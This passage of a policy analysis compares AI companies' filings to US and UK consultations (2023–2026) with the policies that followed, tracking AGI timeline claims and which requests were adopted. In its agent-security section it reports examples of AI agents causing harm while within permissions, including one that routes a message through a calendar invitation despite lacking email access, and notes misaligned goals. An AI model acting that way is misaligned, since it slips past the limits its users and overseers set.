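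Google wanted limits on developers' liability for what customers do, and one line in the plan helps with that. The Federal Trade Commission is to review investigations begun under Biden so that they don't advance "theories of liability" that unduly burden AI innovation. This is much narrower than Google's principle and concerns only one agency.

The plan contains nothing on fair use, although three large developers had asked for help with copyright, OpenAI in the most dramatic terms. Soon after the deadline, the law firm Mintz (2025) had listed the use of copyrighted material among the subjects of the comments. Trump sided with the developers in his speech at the launch, saying that they could not be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from. Because that remark doesn't require any department to act, the grade for the copyright request stays at "absent".

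The plan was much more favorable to open models. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly and promised a "supportive environment" for open releases. The White House's reasoning resembled Meta's. Meta warned, in a passage quoted by Platformer, that Chinese companies would otherwise "set the AI standard on which the world builds", and the White House wrote that open models "could become global standards" in some areas and so had strategic value. Meta also asked that agencies use open models wherever possible, but the plan did not go that far. It sought to encourage smaller businesses to use them and recommended a purchasing system that would let agencies choose among several models, which was closer to Google's request.

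The Action Plan seems to echo Anthropic's letter most clearly on the use of AI in federal offices. Anthropic wrote that its proposal would in effect provide "every government worker with an AI-powered assistant". The White House told all agencies to give frontier language models, and training, to every employee whose work could benefit, "to the maximum extent practicable". It also asked the Defense Department to list the workflows it most wanted to automate, a smaller version of the inventory Anthropic had proposed for the whole government.

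**Labor statistics.** Anthropic wanted the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to two surveys, one on how people spend their time and one of businesses. The White House preferred data that agencies "already collect", which is cheaper and quicker. But asking firms only whether they use AI doesn't show which tasks AI has taken over, which is what Anthropic wanted to measure.

### Which matches could show influence

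The AI Action Plan does not directly show what it took from the submissions. It cites executive orders, statutes and the vice president's Paris speech, but not the consultation or any company's filing.

Much of the agreement arose because the companies were endorsing existing policy. In its letter, Anthropic praised the administration for making domestic energy supply a "Day 1 priority" before asking for more of it. OpenAI (2025) introduced its ideas on public finance by supporting "solutions already proposed by this Administration", including a sovereign wealth fund, which the final plan doesn't mention. In his January order, Trump had also told the White House budget office to rewrite the rules on how agencies use and buy AI. So the requests on energy, and on federal purchasing in general, are little evidence of influence, whatever their grade. The IAPP's finding that the plan went beyond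 the comments on permits supports this.

The Action Plan adopted a slightly smaller share of the requests that several developers made than of the other requests, which suggests that officials were not responding to the volume of demand.

| Group of requests | Number | Adopted | Adopted in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by one large developer | 13 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Made by several | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
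| Made by Anthropic, alone or with others | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Made only by companies without a date | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

These numbers are small, so splitting or merging a few requests would change them. Where one large developer made a request, dozens of think tanks and trade associations may have made it too.

Three matches deserve more attention than the others. The first is OpenAI's request that the government compare American AI with that of "competitors and adversaries" and check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". In one recommendation, the White House told CAISI to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, and to assess adversaries' systems for backdoors and malign foreign influence. The ideas and the department are the same, and the language is similar. This is probably the closest parallel between the plan and any developer's letter. However, the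 words are standard in national security writing, and DeepSeek's success in January had given officials a reason to think about Chinese models.

The AI testing institute at NIST also survived, although planned job cuts had left its future in doubt in February 2025. The vice president was mocking "hand-wringing about safety" at the time, so asking to keep a safety institute created under Biden went against the administration's mood, unlike asking for faster permits. In June, the Commerce Department kept the institute but dropped "safety" from its name and described its work in terms of standards and national security. This fits OpenAI's suggestion of "reimagining" the institute. Industry support may well have helped, but it came from three companies, two of which gave no AGI timeline when making the request.

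The third is Anthropic's request that intelligence agencies give priority to foreign rivals' AI development. No other large developer made this request, and the plan's wording is close to Anthropic's. But national security staff who were worried about a race with China are very unlikely to have needed an AI company to suggest it.

Some of the plan's most distinctive proposals did not come from Anthropic's or OpenAI's letters. Neither company had asked for the research program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), control and robustness, to be led by the Pentagon's research agency. Nor had they asked for the requirement that federally funded research institutions use only suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen the sequences ordered and verify customers' identities. The requirement that government suppliers keep their models free of "ideological bias" was the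 administration's own. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that Trump put it into effect with an executive order on the day the plan was released.

An official's account of the drafting would be better evidence of the submissions' influence than any comparison of texts. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the main staff drafter. Ball had written a newsletter on AI policy before joining the government, so he already had opinions on the subject. The companies also lobbied officials. Anthropic spent $910,000 and OpenAI $620,000 on lobbying from April to June 2025, according to disclosures reported by Transformer. Even if a request succeeded because a company made it, the submission may not have been what persuaded officials.

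### Whether a date helped

Anthropic took part in 16 of the 23 requests, and the White House adopted nine of those (56%) at least in part. It did the same for four of the seven (57%) made only by companies that gave no date. It fully adopted four of the 16 (25%) and three of the seven (43%). These results show no sign that including a date helped, though there are too few requests to show that it hurt.

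Two requests had the same outcome whether or not the developer gave a date for the arrival of powerful AI. Anthropic, which gave a year, and OpenAI and Google, which did not, all asked for federal testing, and the plan included it. Anthropic and OpenAI also asked for restrictions on chips for running models, and the plan did not include them.

The plan omitted or weakened the requests that depended most on an early date for AGI. It leaves out the H20 controls, the study of the tax base and the 50-gigawatt target, which had its own deadline. It includes a weaker version of the request for better labor statistics. The items the White House adopted in full from Anthropic's list were testing, permits, federal land and intelligence on rivals, all of which an official could support without accepting any claim about 2027.

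The forecast could still have influenced the plan indirectly. Anthropic told OSTP to expect "dramatic capability advancements" within two to four years, especially in areas connected with biological weapons and cybersecurity, and the White House expected new risks in the same areas in the near future. The drafters may have accepted that the matter was urgent but left out Anthropic's timeline. But many others were warning about those two areas in 2025, including the international panel of scientists whose report Anthropic cited, so the passage doesn't prove that Anthropic's timeline persuaded anyone.

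### How Anthropic, OpenAI and outside experts judged the match

On the day of publication, Anthropic claimed that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. This is broadly true of testing, permits and federal adoption, but Anthropic's list of matches overstates the overlap. In the first item, Anthropic says the plan tasks the budget office with addressing "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal AI adoption. Those words come almost exactly from Anthropic's March letter, and the plan has no such recommendation. It gives the budget office smaller jobs, such as helping with the purchasing system and running pilot projects in agencies that serve the public.

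Another item is the new request for information about federal regulations that hinder AI. Anthropic had asked more narrowly for an effort to remove barriers to AI inside federal agencies. A third item, on updating procurement standards to remove barriers, does not mention that the plan's main change to those standards was to add a condition about ideological bias.

Anthropic wanted the White House to do more on transparency, meaning public reporting on safety tests and capabilities, and objected to the reversal on H20 chip exports. Like the administration, it disliked a patchwork of state laws, but it opposed stopping states from protecting their citizens if the federal government failed to act. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, had asked for federal preemption without waiting for Congress to pass safety rules.

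In an October letter to OSTP, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased that the plan recognized the importance of chips, data, talent and energy, and thanked the office for involving companies in its policymaking. OpenAI did not claim in that passage that any particular recommendation came from its filing.

Safety groups had expected much worse. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer the plan was "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, saw it as a step in the right direction but also a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control explicitly. Anthropic's and OpenAI's letters didn't explicitly discuss loss of control either, so the White House can't have left it out because it ignored them.

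Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, still discussed which of the plan's proposals would address "critical AGI risks". That is a reasonable way to use the plan, since tests for dangerous capabilities are useful whatever the systems are called, but it doesn't show what the drafters had in mind. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, put the frontier testing section first among the parts that excited the Institute for Law & AI, but thought the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency actions that followed.

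### What happened to the main requests

The government acted fastest on permits. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal approval of large data centers and the power equipment that serves them. In its October letter, OpenAI welcomed a further move by the Department of Energy, made the week before, to simplify state-by-state processes that OpenAI considered one of the biggest barriers to building.

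The Commerce Department had already announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's larger top tier were both proposed amendments to that rule. Anthropic lost the caps and licence reviews that its amendment was meant to tighten. OpenAI lost the three tiers but still got much of what it wanted them for, because a second order signed with the plan set up a program to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad.

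In April 2025, about five weeks after Anthropic's letter, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. This looked like a success for Anthropic, although officials had reportedly been discussing such a step since January. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, and the plan appeared nine days later without naming the chip. Anthropic argued that keeping the controls would be consistent with the plan's own case for denying computing power to adversaries. This argument had some merit, because the H20 had better memory bandwidth than any Chinese-made chip. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory, and it limits how well a model can reason through a task. Anthropic also doubted that buying American chips would distract China from building its own.

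After the plan, the administration moved further from this request by loosening controls on chip sales to China. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such sales case by case. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. Anthropic had worried that middle-tier countries could buy up to 1,700 H100s without review and that some might reach China. Less than a year later, Chinese customers could apply to buy a better chip directly. If the grades covered government action after the plan, this request would be graded "contradicted".

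The developers who wanted relief from state laws made progress after July 2025. Early that month, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which may explain the plan's caution. On 11 December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order alone can't preempt a state law, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a legislative proposal.

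The White House published recommendations to Congress for a national AI framework on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development, while leaving states some powers, such as protecting children. It also wanted to stop states from penalizing developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models, which is close to the liability principle in Google's filing. These measures would have no force unless Congress passed them, but the administration had now taken up preemption in the form OpenAI and Google requested a year earlier.

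The March recommendations also include the administration's view that training a model on copyrighted works does not break the law, and they advise Congress to leave the question to the courts. This is roughly the government support OpenAI had asked for, but less than the executive order Meta wanted. On this scale, it would move fair use from "absent" to "adopted in part". Neither company had based its request on a date for AGI.

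## Other US consultations from 2023 to 2026

US agencies asked for written comments on AI policy at least six other times between 2023 and early 2026, and frontier developers replied each time. Anthropic repeated its date for powerful AI in its April 2025 comments on chip exports but gave no date in its March 2026 comments on the security of AI agents. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that AGI was near but had dropped the claim by October.

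### Accountability in 2023 and open models in 2024

In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked what policies would make AI developers accountable for their systems. It received roughly 1,447 comments (NTIA, 2023). OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on 12 June, does not mention AGI or give a date for any future capability. Its closest reference is to "future generations" of the most capable models.

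Three weeks earlier, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders had written on the company's blog that AI could conceivably surpass experts in most fields within ten years.

OpenAI's earlier submission gave no date for AGI and asked for much stricter regulation than the company would in 2025. It supported registration and licensing for the most capable future models. Developers could need a licence to build a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, and keeping the licence could require them to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. OpenAI compared this with licensing in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. By March 2025 it was telling officials that AGI was near, yet it wanted testing to be voluntary and state rules to be preempted. The change of administration explains this shift better than the approach of AGI does, since the approach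 of AGI should have made OpenAI's later request the stricter one.

The opening of Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) notes that no robust process existed for evaluating current AI or the "more capable systems of the future", but gives no date for those future systems. Anthropic wanted better evaluations and an auditing framework that agencies could use. According to *Charting a path to AI accountability*, the company also wanted guidance on how far rival companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

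NTIA's March 2024 report on accountability recommended that the government require independent audits of high-risk AI systems. This was close to Anthropic's request for an auditing framework, but it did not go as far as the licence OpenAI had supported.

In its consultation on open models, NTIA asked how governments and companies could make decisions that would remain useful as the technology changed, which gave developers a natural place to offer a forecast. Meta's answer to this question takes up about one page of a filing of at least 47 pages. The filing's summary and introduction give no date for AGI. The closest they come to a forecast is an estimate, taken from Forbes, that training the next generation of language models would cost over $1 billion "within a few years". Meta used it to explain why a developer might decide not to give a model away.

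Meta asked NTIA to stress the importance of open models to the United States, and to support common standards for assessing risk and a federal law that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models for risks but not restrict them for the time being, which was most of what Meta wanted. A forecast of how fast the models will improve would have helped NTIA judge how long to leave them unrestricted.

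### Anthropic's date in the chip export consultation

The Commerce Department took comments on the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. Anthropic filed on 29 April, nearly eight weeks after its letter on the AI Action Plan. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts a time on advanced AI in three places:

- "Extremely powerful AI systems" will be built "in the next few years".
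- Powerful AI "may emerge by 2027".
- Powerful AI "will be built during this administration, emerging as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

The third statement combines two sentences from the March letter without changing the dates. The second statement is new. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, but "may" means the claim is still only a possibility with a date attached.

Anthropic also defined powerful AI in two ways. In the main text, it repeated the four properties from March, including the intellect of a Nobel laureate. In a footnote, it defined the term as systems that are a "major advancement beyond today's AI model capabilities", a standard that almost any two years of progress would meet.

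The bigger change was that in April Anthropic used the date as a premise for its main request, which was to keep the Diffusion Rule and strengthen it. In March it had used the date mostly to introduce powerful AI. Anthropic now argued that the first nation to develop powerful AI would gain "a decisive strategic advantage", and that export controls would have their full effect only if the government applied them immediately.

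But the premise partly conflicts with another of Anthropic's arguments. The company wrote that the rule's benefits would "compound with time", because China would be stuck with chips below a fixed limit while American chips kept improving. It cited estimates from Epoch AI that American laboratories had been increasing their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese ones threefold since late 2021. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows by two-thirds each year.

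| Years at these rates | Growth in the American lead |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8-fold |
| 5 | 13-fold |
| 10 | 165-fold |

If powerful AI arrived in 2027, it would be more urgent to start the controls, but the rule would have only about two years to work and, on this trend, would achieve far less than it could by 2035. Real growth rates would not stay fixed for ten years, especially if China learned to build better chips.

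Anthropic wrote that export controls had "seemingly" already slowed China, but the slowdown it described began in late 2021, and the United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The controls therefore cannot explain roughly the first year of the slowdown. Anthropic did disclose that Epoch considered some of its estimates for individual Chinese models speculative.

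Anthropic also predicted that by 2027, training a model on older chips that comply with the rule could cost ten times as much. On its website, it linked this prediction to chip performance doubling every two years. One doubling between 2025 and 2027 would account for only a factor of two, so the remaining factor of five would have to come from compliant chips already being far behind in 2025.

Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the web page it published the next day, proposes three changes to the rule. Anthropic wanted to let middle-tier countries with secure data centers get more chips through agreements with the US government. It also repeated its March requests for a lower limit on chip orders that don't need a licence and for more enforcement funding. To support the funding request, it cited examples of smuggling, including processors hidden in fake pregnancy bumps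 and graphics chips packed with live lobsters.

On the web page, Anthropic says only that powerful new systems will arrive "in the coming years". In March it had done the reverse and given the public a firmer date than it gave officials, so it did not consistently say more to one audience than to the other.

Two days before the consultation closed, the government announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so the main request rates "contradicted" on the scale used for the AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* later quoted the Commerce Department as saying it would not return to the "burdensome" rule.

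Anthropic had wanted the rule to ensure that companies built new AI infrastructure in America, and this aim survived in another form. According to Tom's Hardware, the licences for chip exports to the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. The administration could want that investment whether or not powerful AI arrives in 2027.

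### The research strategy and the missing date

On the day Anthropic filed its comment about chips, NITRD, acting for OSTP, opened a consultation on how to rewrite the national strategy for AI research. It closed on 29 May 2025. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), posted on 11 June, contains 333 responses, about a thirtieth of the number in the AI Action Plan consultation.

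The strategy was to cover the next three to five years of federal research, up to 2028 or 2030, so timelines are more relevant here than in most consultations. If Anthropic's forecast was right, AI could match Nobel laureates before the strategy expired, and officials would have to plan for machines to do much of the research.

Washington Technology's *Industry calls for more research funding, public-private partnerships* describes the replies of Anthropic, Google, Amazon and IBM and reports no AGI timeline from any of them. All four wanted sustained federal research funding. Google and Amazon asked the government to play a strong role in technical standards, and Google proposed training scientists to use AI as "the next scientific instrument". IBM recommended research into alternatives to the transformer, the design behind systems such as ChatGPT, because it thought transformers had problems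 with explainability, energy use and made-up answers. It said this research was needed to keep America dominant in AI "well into the coming decades". That would be a strange horizon if IBM expected AGI within two or three years, though it may not have meant the phrase as a forecast.

Anthropic asked mainly for funding for mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and wanted universities and nonprofits to take part. In Washington Technology's extract, Anthropic referred to "increasingly powerful systems" without saying how powerful they would be or when they would arrive.

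The absence of a date is odd because the date was central to an essay Amodei had just published, "The Urgency of Interpretability". He feared that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before researchers understood it well enough to deploy it safely. Ordinary research grants might produce that understanding in time if powerful AI is fifteen years away, but may not if it is two years away. A newspaper summary could have left out a date that was in the filing. Anthropic also had less need to repeat one, since NITRD said it would also consider the replies to the March consultation.

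Anthropic's May filing asked for interpretability research, which its March letter had not. Two months later, the AI Action Plan set up a research program on interpretability, control and robustness, and said that the forthcoming strategy should give priority to those subjects. The plan matches Anthropic's request well, and officials would have had time to use its comments. But many academic researchers had been asking for the same thing for years, and there is no evidence that citing a date for powerful AI helped.

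### OpenAI's letter of October 2025

In autumn 2025, OSTP asked the public which regulations were hindering the adoption of AI. Khosla, Fisher and Randolph (2025), in *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI*, called this "precisely the wrong question" because it assumed that less regulation was the answer. They reported that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had asked for tiered, enforceable rules in its reply, and that civil rights groups wanted AI systems used in housing and lending to be fair and transparent.

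OpenAI sent its reply of 27 October to Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP. In it, Lehane (2025) mentioned AGI twice, both times to state the company's mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". He no longer wrote that America was approaching AGI. He again mentioned China's deadline, a "goal to overtake the US and lead the world on AI by 2030", and again cited no source for it.

He also did not indicate when AI would do research itself, and mentioned scientific discoveries only among AI's general benefits. The next day, Altman announced in a livestream that OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He admitted that the company might miss these goals, but they would still have been more useful to a science office than most of the letter, because an automated researcher could change which projects the government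 should fund and how fast AI improves.

Lehane's main request was a national target of 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year, to close what he called the "electron gap" with China. He reported that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. Meeting the target would roughly double the US figure, to less than a quarter of China's.

He wrote that China's addition was more than half of global growth in electricity, and that the United States "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%". The 12% must be the American addition as a share of China's, although the wording suggests a share of global growth. If 51 gigawatts were 12% of global growth, the world would have added 425 gigawatts, less than China added alone.

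| | Anthropic, March 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 50 gigawatts in total | 100 gigawatts a year |
| Purpose | The AI industry | The whole country, including replacing old plants |
| Deadline | 2027 | None |
| Stated basis | Projected size of training clusters | China's rate of construction |

Lehane wanted the country to build 100 gigawatts each year, ten times OpenAI's own total commitment. He said the company's announced Stargate sites came to nearly seven gigawatts of that commitment, but not how much of the 100 gigawatts AI would use. Because the request includes neither that estimate nor a deadline, it depends on whether America should try to keep up with China's construction, not on when AGI arrives.

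China's electricity supply also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments from April. Anthropic had stressed that Huawei's newest chip did only half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. China can tolerate inefficient chips more easily than the US because it adds over 400 gigawatts of power capacity in a year, compared with 51 in the US.

In the letter, Lehane also made long-term requests for a national reserve of copper, aluminum, rare earths and semiconductor materials, and for wider tax credits for factories. OpenAI promised to help 10 million Americans improve their AI skills by 2030. That promise is somewhat hard to reconcile with Altman's view that AGI would probably come during Trump's term, since nobody knows which AI skills would be useful a year after AGI.

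On regulation, Lehane asked for more than he had in March. In March he wanted to preempt state rules on frontier model "security" for companies that worked with the government's testing body, since renamed CAISI. In October he widened this to "security and safety", four weeks after California enacted SB 53, a safety law for frontier developers. He also wanted to make CAISI the companies' "front door" to the federal government, give it enough staff, have it report annually on its tests, and exempt the technical data companies shared with it from freedom of information requests.

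The AI Action Plan left out quicker security approval under FedRAMP, but OpenAI had already received it. Lehane praised a new process, FedRAMP 20X, and special help for AI products for replacing much of the old paperwork. A request's absence from the plan therefore didn't always mean that the government had refused it, and this one had succeeded without a date for AGI.

The administration later put more of the cost of electricity on the companies. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed a voluntary pledge to pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers need instead of passing the costs on to consumers, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Lehane had suggested federal grants, loans and tax credits for much of the equipment.

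### The security of AI agents in 2026

On 8 January 2026, CAISI asked for comments on the security of AI agents. Agents are systems that take actions such as sending emails or running code, often over many steps. Replies were due by 9 March, and CAISI said they might inform its tests, guidelines and research (Federal Register, 2026). NIST described any resulting guidelines as voluntary.

Unlike OSTP in March 2025, CAISI explicitly asked about the future. It asked how threats to agents were likely to evolve and how security practices should change in response to the "likely future evolution" of what agents can do.

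Anthropic (2026) answered both questions on the last day without giving any date for powerful AI. It expected attacks on agents to increase as companies trusted them with more sensitive data, and cheaper models to match the expensive ones of the day, but did not say when either would happen. The period named in its 2025 letter was due to begin about nine months later.

Anthropic reported that its own research had found productivity gains within the company of roughly two to three times compared with a year earlier. It used the figure to show that agents were economically valuable. It could also have based a forecast on the figure by arguing that AI was speeding up AI research, which is an important part of the case for AGI arriving soon.

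Anthropic mainly asked for shared definitions and ways to measure security. It pointed out that NIST's guidance covers outsiders who attack an AI system and people who misuse one, but not an agent that works as designed and still does something harmful. It gave examples in which the agent stays within its permissions. In one, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a particular person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. In another, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation.

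Anthropic called this kind of failure "the central case" for agents. It noted that NIST's 2024 draft guidance on generative AI had listed misaligned goals as a risk, and that the final version omitted them. The filing partly answers readers who had complained that the March 2025 letter covered only misuse and the race with China, because it told the government that AI could cause harm without a malicious user. However, its examples are accidents in office work, and it does not mention that Anthropic's leaders worried about human extinction.

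Anthropic divided an agent into four layers: the model, its tools, the software that runs it step by step, and the computing environment around it. A model that follows a malicious instruction can do little damage if the environment gives it access to only one folder. Anthropic wanted NIST to help companies test all four layers, and thought officials should prefer shared measurements and open standards to technical mandates.

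*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 substantive comments for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. The most common request, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend NIST's existing frameworks to agents rather than create new ones. Microsoft agreed with Anthropic that the official definition of a security incident doesn't fit an authorized agent that causes harm, and Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents. OpenAI addressed the question about future threats. The only dated forecast among the review's ten main findings came from the Consumer Technology Association, which expected $450 billion to $650 billion in annual revenue by 2030.

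Wallsten and Oh Lam also doubted that voluntary standards stay voluntary. Courts may use a NIST standard to decide whether a company was negligent, and insurers and government buyers may require it. The difference between guidance, which Anthropic prefers, and mandates could therefore be smaller than it seems, especially for a small company that has to follow a standard written around another company's product.

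That spring, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns were holding back adoption. Commenters saw a role for the government in offering guidance, helping companies share information and promoting standards. The summary covers much of what Anthropic wanted, but it also reflects the requests of dozens of others and is not a decision to grant them.

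### Since the White House accord

Six AI companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 and agreed to internal controls and outside audits. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will work with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

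Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reported that the Force would hold its first meeting at the end of October, to discuss how existing laws could apply to AI. No request for written comments was publicly known by then. If the Force relies on meetings instead, the public may never learn which dates for AGI the companies give it. MeriTalk reported that Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, told CNBC the group was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself.

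Future filings may also be harder to interpret because, on the day of the accord, Trump ordered officials to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. A company that adopts the government's term could now write that superintelligence already exists when it is referring only to 2026 chatbots.

### Whether the subject or the date explains the changes

| Date | Company | Subject | Wording on timing |
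|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | OpenAI | Accountability | "future generations", no date |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | AI Action Plan | "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | AI Action Plan | "approaches" AGI; China's goal for 2030 |
| April 2025 | Anthropic | Chip exports | "may emerge by 2027" |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Research strategy | None reported by Washington Technology |
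| October 2025 | OpenAI | Rules that hinder AI | No claim about AGI; China's goal for 2030 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Agent security | None |

Anthropic included its forecast when the subject was America's position in the world but not when it was technical security. The subject explains this pattern better than the date of filing. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, on Anthropic's behalf, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", and Amodei repeated his forecast in softer terms in January. These statements make it less likely that Anthropic stopped making the forecast soon after April 2025 because it had lost confidence or the deadline was uncomfortably close. Two months after Amodei's statement, the company left the forecast out of its filing on agents, although CAISI had asked about the future. The research strategy probably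 fits the pattern too, but that case relies on a press report.

Who reads a submission could also affect whether it gives a date. A Senate committee on foreign relations and the officials who control chip exports are used to arguments about rivals, while CAISI's specialists wanted examples and working practices. However, OSTP commissioned the consultations on both the AI Action Plan and the research strategy, and Anthropic seems to have given a date only in its submission on the AI Action Plan.

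The change in OpenAI's claims is harder to explain, because its two 2025 letters went to the same office, had the same signatory and covered broad subjects. OpenAI may have dropped the claim that AGI was near because the October consultation was about regulations, or because it had become more cautious about the term. Both letters mentioned China's 2030 goal, which directly supported OpenAI's request for electricity. Neither Google nor Meta is known to have given a date for AGI in any of these consultations, so their wording had little room to change.

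Saying that powerful AI may arrive by 2027 would have given the government a reason to act at once on Anthropic's chip request, but it would have weakened the company's case on agents. In March 2026, Anthropic asked officials not to mandate particular designs for agents while companies were still experimenting, and it expected safe habits to form through "accumulated experience". An official who knew that agents as capable as Nobel laureates might be less than two years away could reasonably have asked whether there would be enough time to gain that experience.

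## UK consultations and calls for evidence

OpenAI and Google gave no date for AGI in their three main written replies to British consultations between 2023 and 2025, although a House of Lords committee had asked OpenAI how models would develop over the next three years. Both companies based their arguments on investment, growth and competition between countries. The government published a very loose time frame for AGI in February 2024.

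### The 2023 white paper and a twenty-year window

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper (a policy statement that often precedes a law) on regulating AI. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own fields. Anyone could comment until 21 June. The government would publish all respondents' names and all answers, "but not linked together", according to the consultation terms that appear in the Publishers Association's *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* (2023). Readers of the official record therefore can't tell which company made a particular forecast or request. In the AI Action Plan consultation, by contrast, each respondent had to give its name.

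The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the government's response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in February 2024. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic "all supported the UK's approach", but she quoted none of them. The approach left developers with voluntary commitments and no new law specific to them, so their support is unsurprising and doesn't show what each company wanted changed.

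In the response's glossary, the department defined AGI as AI with abilities that equal or exceed people's "across most economically valuable work", citing an OpenAI blog post. It added that a number of AI companies had publicly said they aimed to build AGI and believed it "may be achievable within the next twenty years". It also noted that other experts thought AGI might be many decades away or might never come.

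The department presented AGI as possible within twenty years, or by February 2044. It attributed this possibility to public statements, not to replies to the consultation, and named no company. It used OpenAI's definition of AGI, but its period was twice the ten years that Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had called conceivable in May 2023.

For planning, the department relied on scenarios for AI in 2030 that the Government Office for Science had prepared. The department noted that these would not be government policy.

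The timing of AGI matters most to what the department wrote about legislation. It argued that every country would "ultimately" need some mandatory measures, and set out a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose AI. But it would not hurry, and would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". It wanted to understand the risks better first, and did not specify a year or level of capability at which it would act. Waiting is defensible if AGI is twenty years away, but if it might be three years away, officials could still be studying the risks when it arrived.

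### OpenAI's answer to the House of Lords

Later in 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held an inquiry into large language models. Its first question to OpenAI was how the next generation of models was likely to develop over the next three years and what would drive leaps in capability after that, a more direct question than any OSTP asked the companies.

OpenAI replied on 5 December 2023 that near-future models "will be significantly more capable than their current iterations". It expected models to become more flexible, better tailored to individual users, and able to handle more kinds of input, such as speech and images. Its examples were ChatGPT features it had already launched. It didn't say what a model might be able to do by the end of 2026 or what would drive progress after that.

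The claim is closest to "nearness without a date", although it is about better models, not AGI. It has come true, but almost any progress would have made it true. OpenAI mentioned AGI once, in its mission statement.

The committee also asked how credible a catastrophic risk was, and whether there were warning signs for the next generation of models. OpenAI described its safety work at length, including a new team to prepare for severe risks and a $10 million research fund shared with other companies. It accepted that the risks could grow as models improved, and that the science of measuring them was "still nascent". It gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was. This may have reflected honest uncertainty, but it left out the judgement the committee had asked for.

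On policy, OpenAI wanted more investment in ways of measuring dangerous capabilities, and independent red-teaming, in which outside experts attack a model to find its faults before release. It also wanted countries to coordinate their rules. It supported the AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the UK government had already launched the previous month and has since renamed the AI Security Institute.

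OpenAI told the NTIA in Washington that developers might need a licence to build the most capable models. Six months later, it didn't repeat that to the Lords. On this subject, it said only that better testing would help officials decide which systems should face "heightened safety obligations".

The most widely quoted part of the letter is about copyright. OpenAI wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It believed that copyright law did not forbid training, so it asked for no new exception.

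The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) reported in February. It disagreed with OpenAI on copyright, and thought it unfair for technology firms to use other people's work commercially without permission or compensation. It gave a time frame for existential risks, though not for AGI, judging that they were almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to within ten. The committee did not base that judgement on any date supplied by OpenAI.

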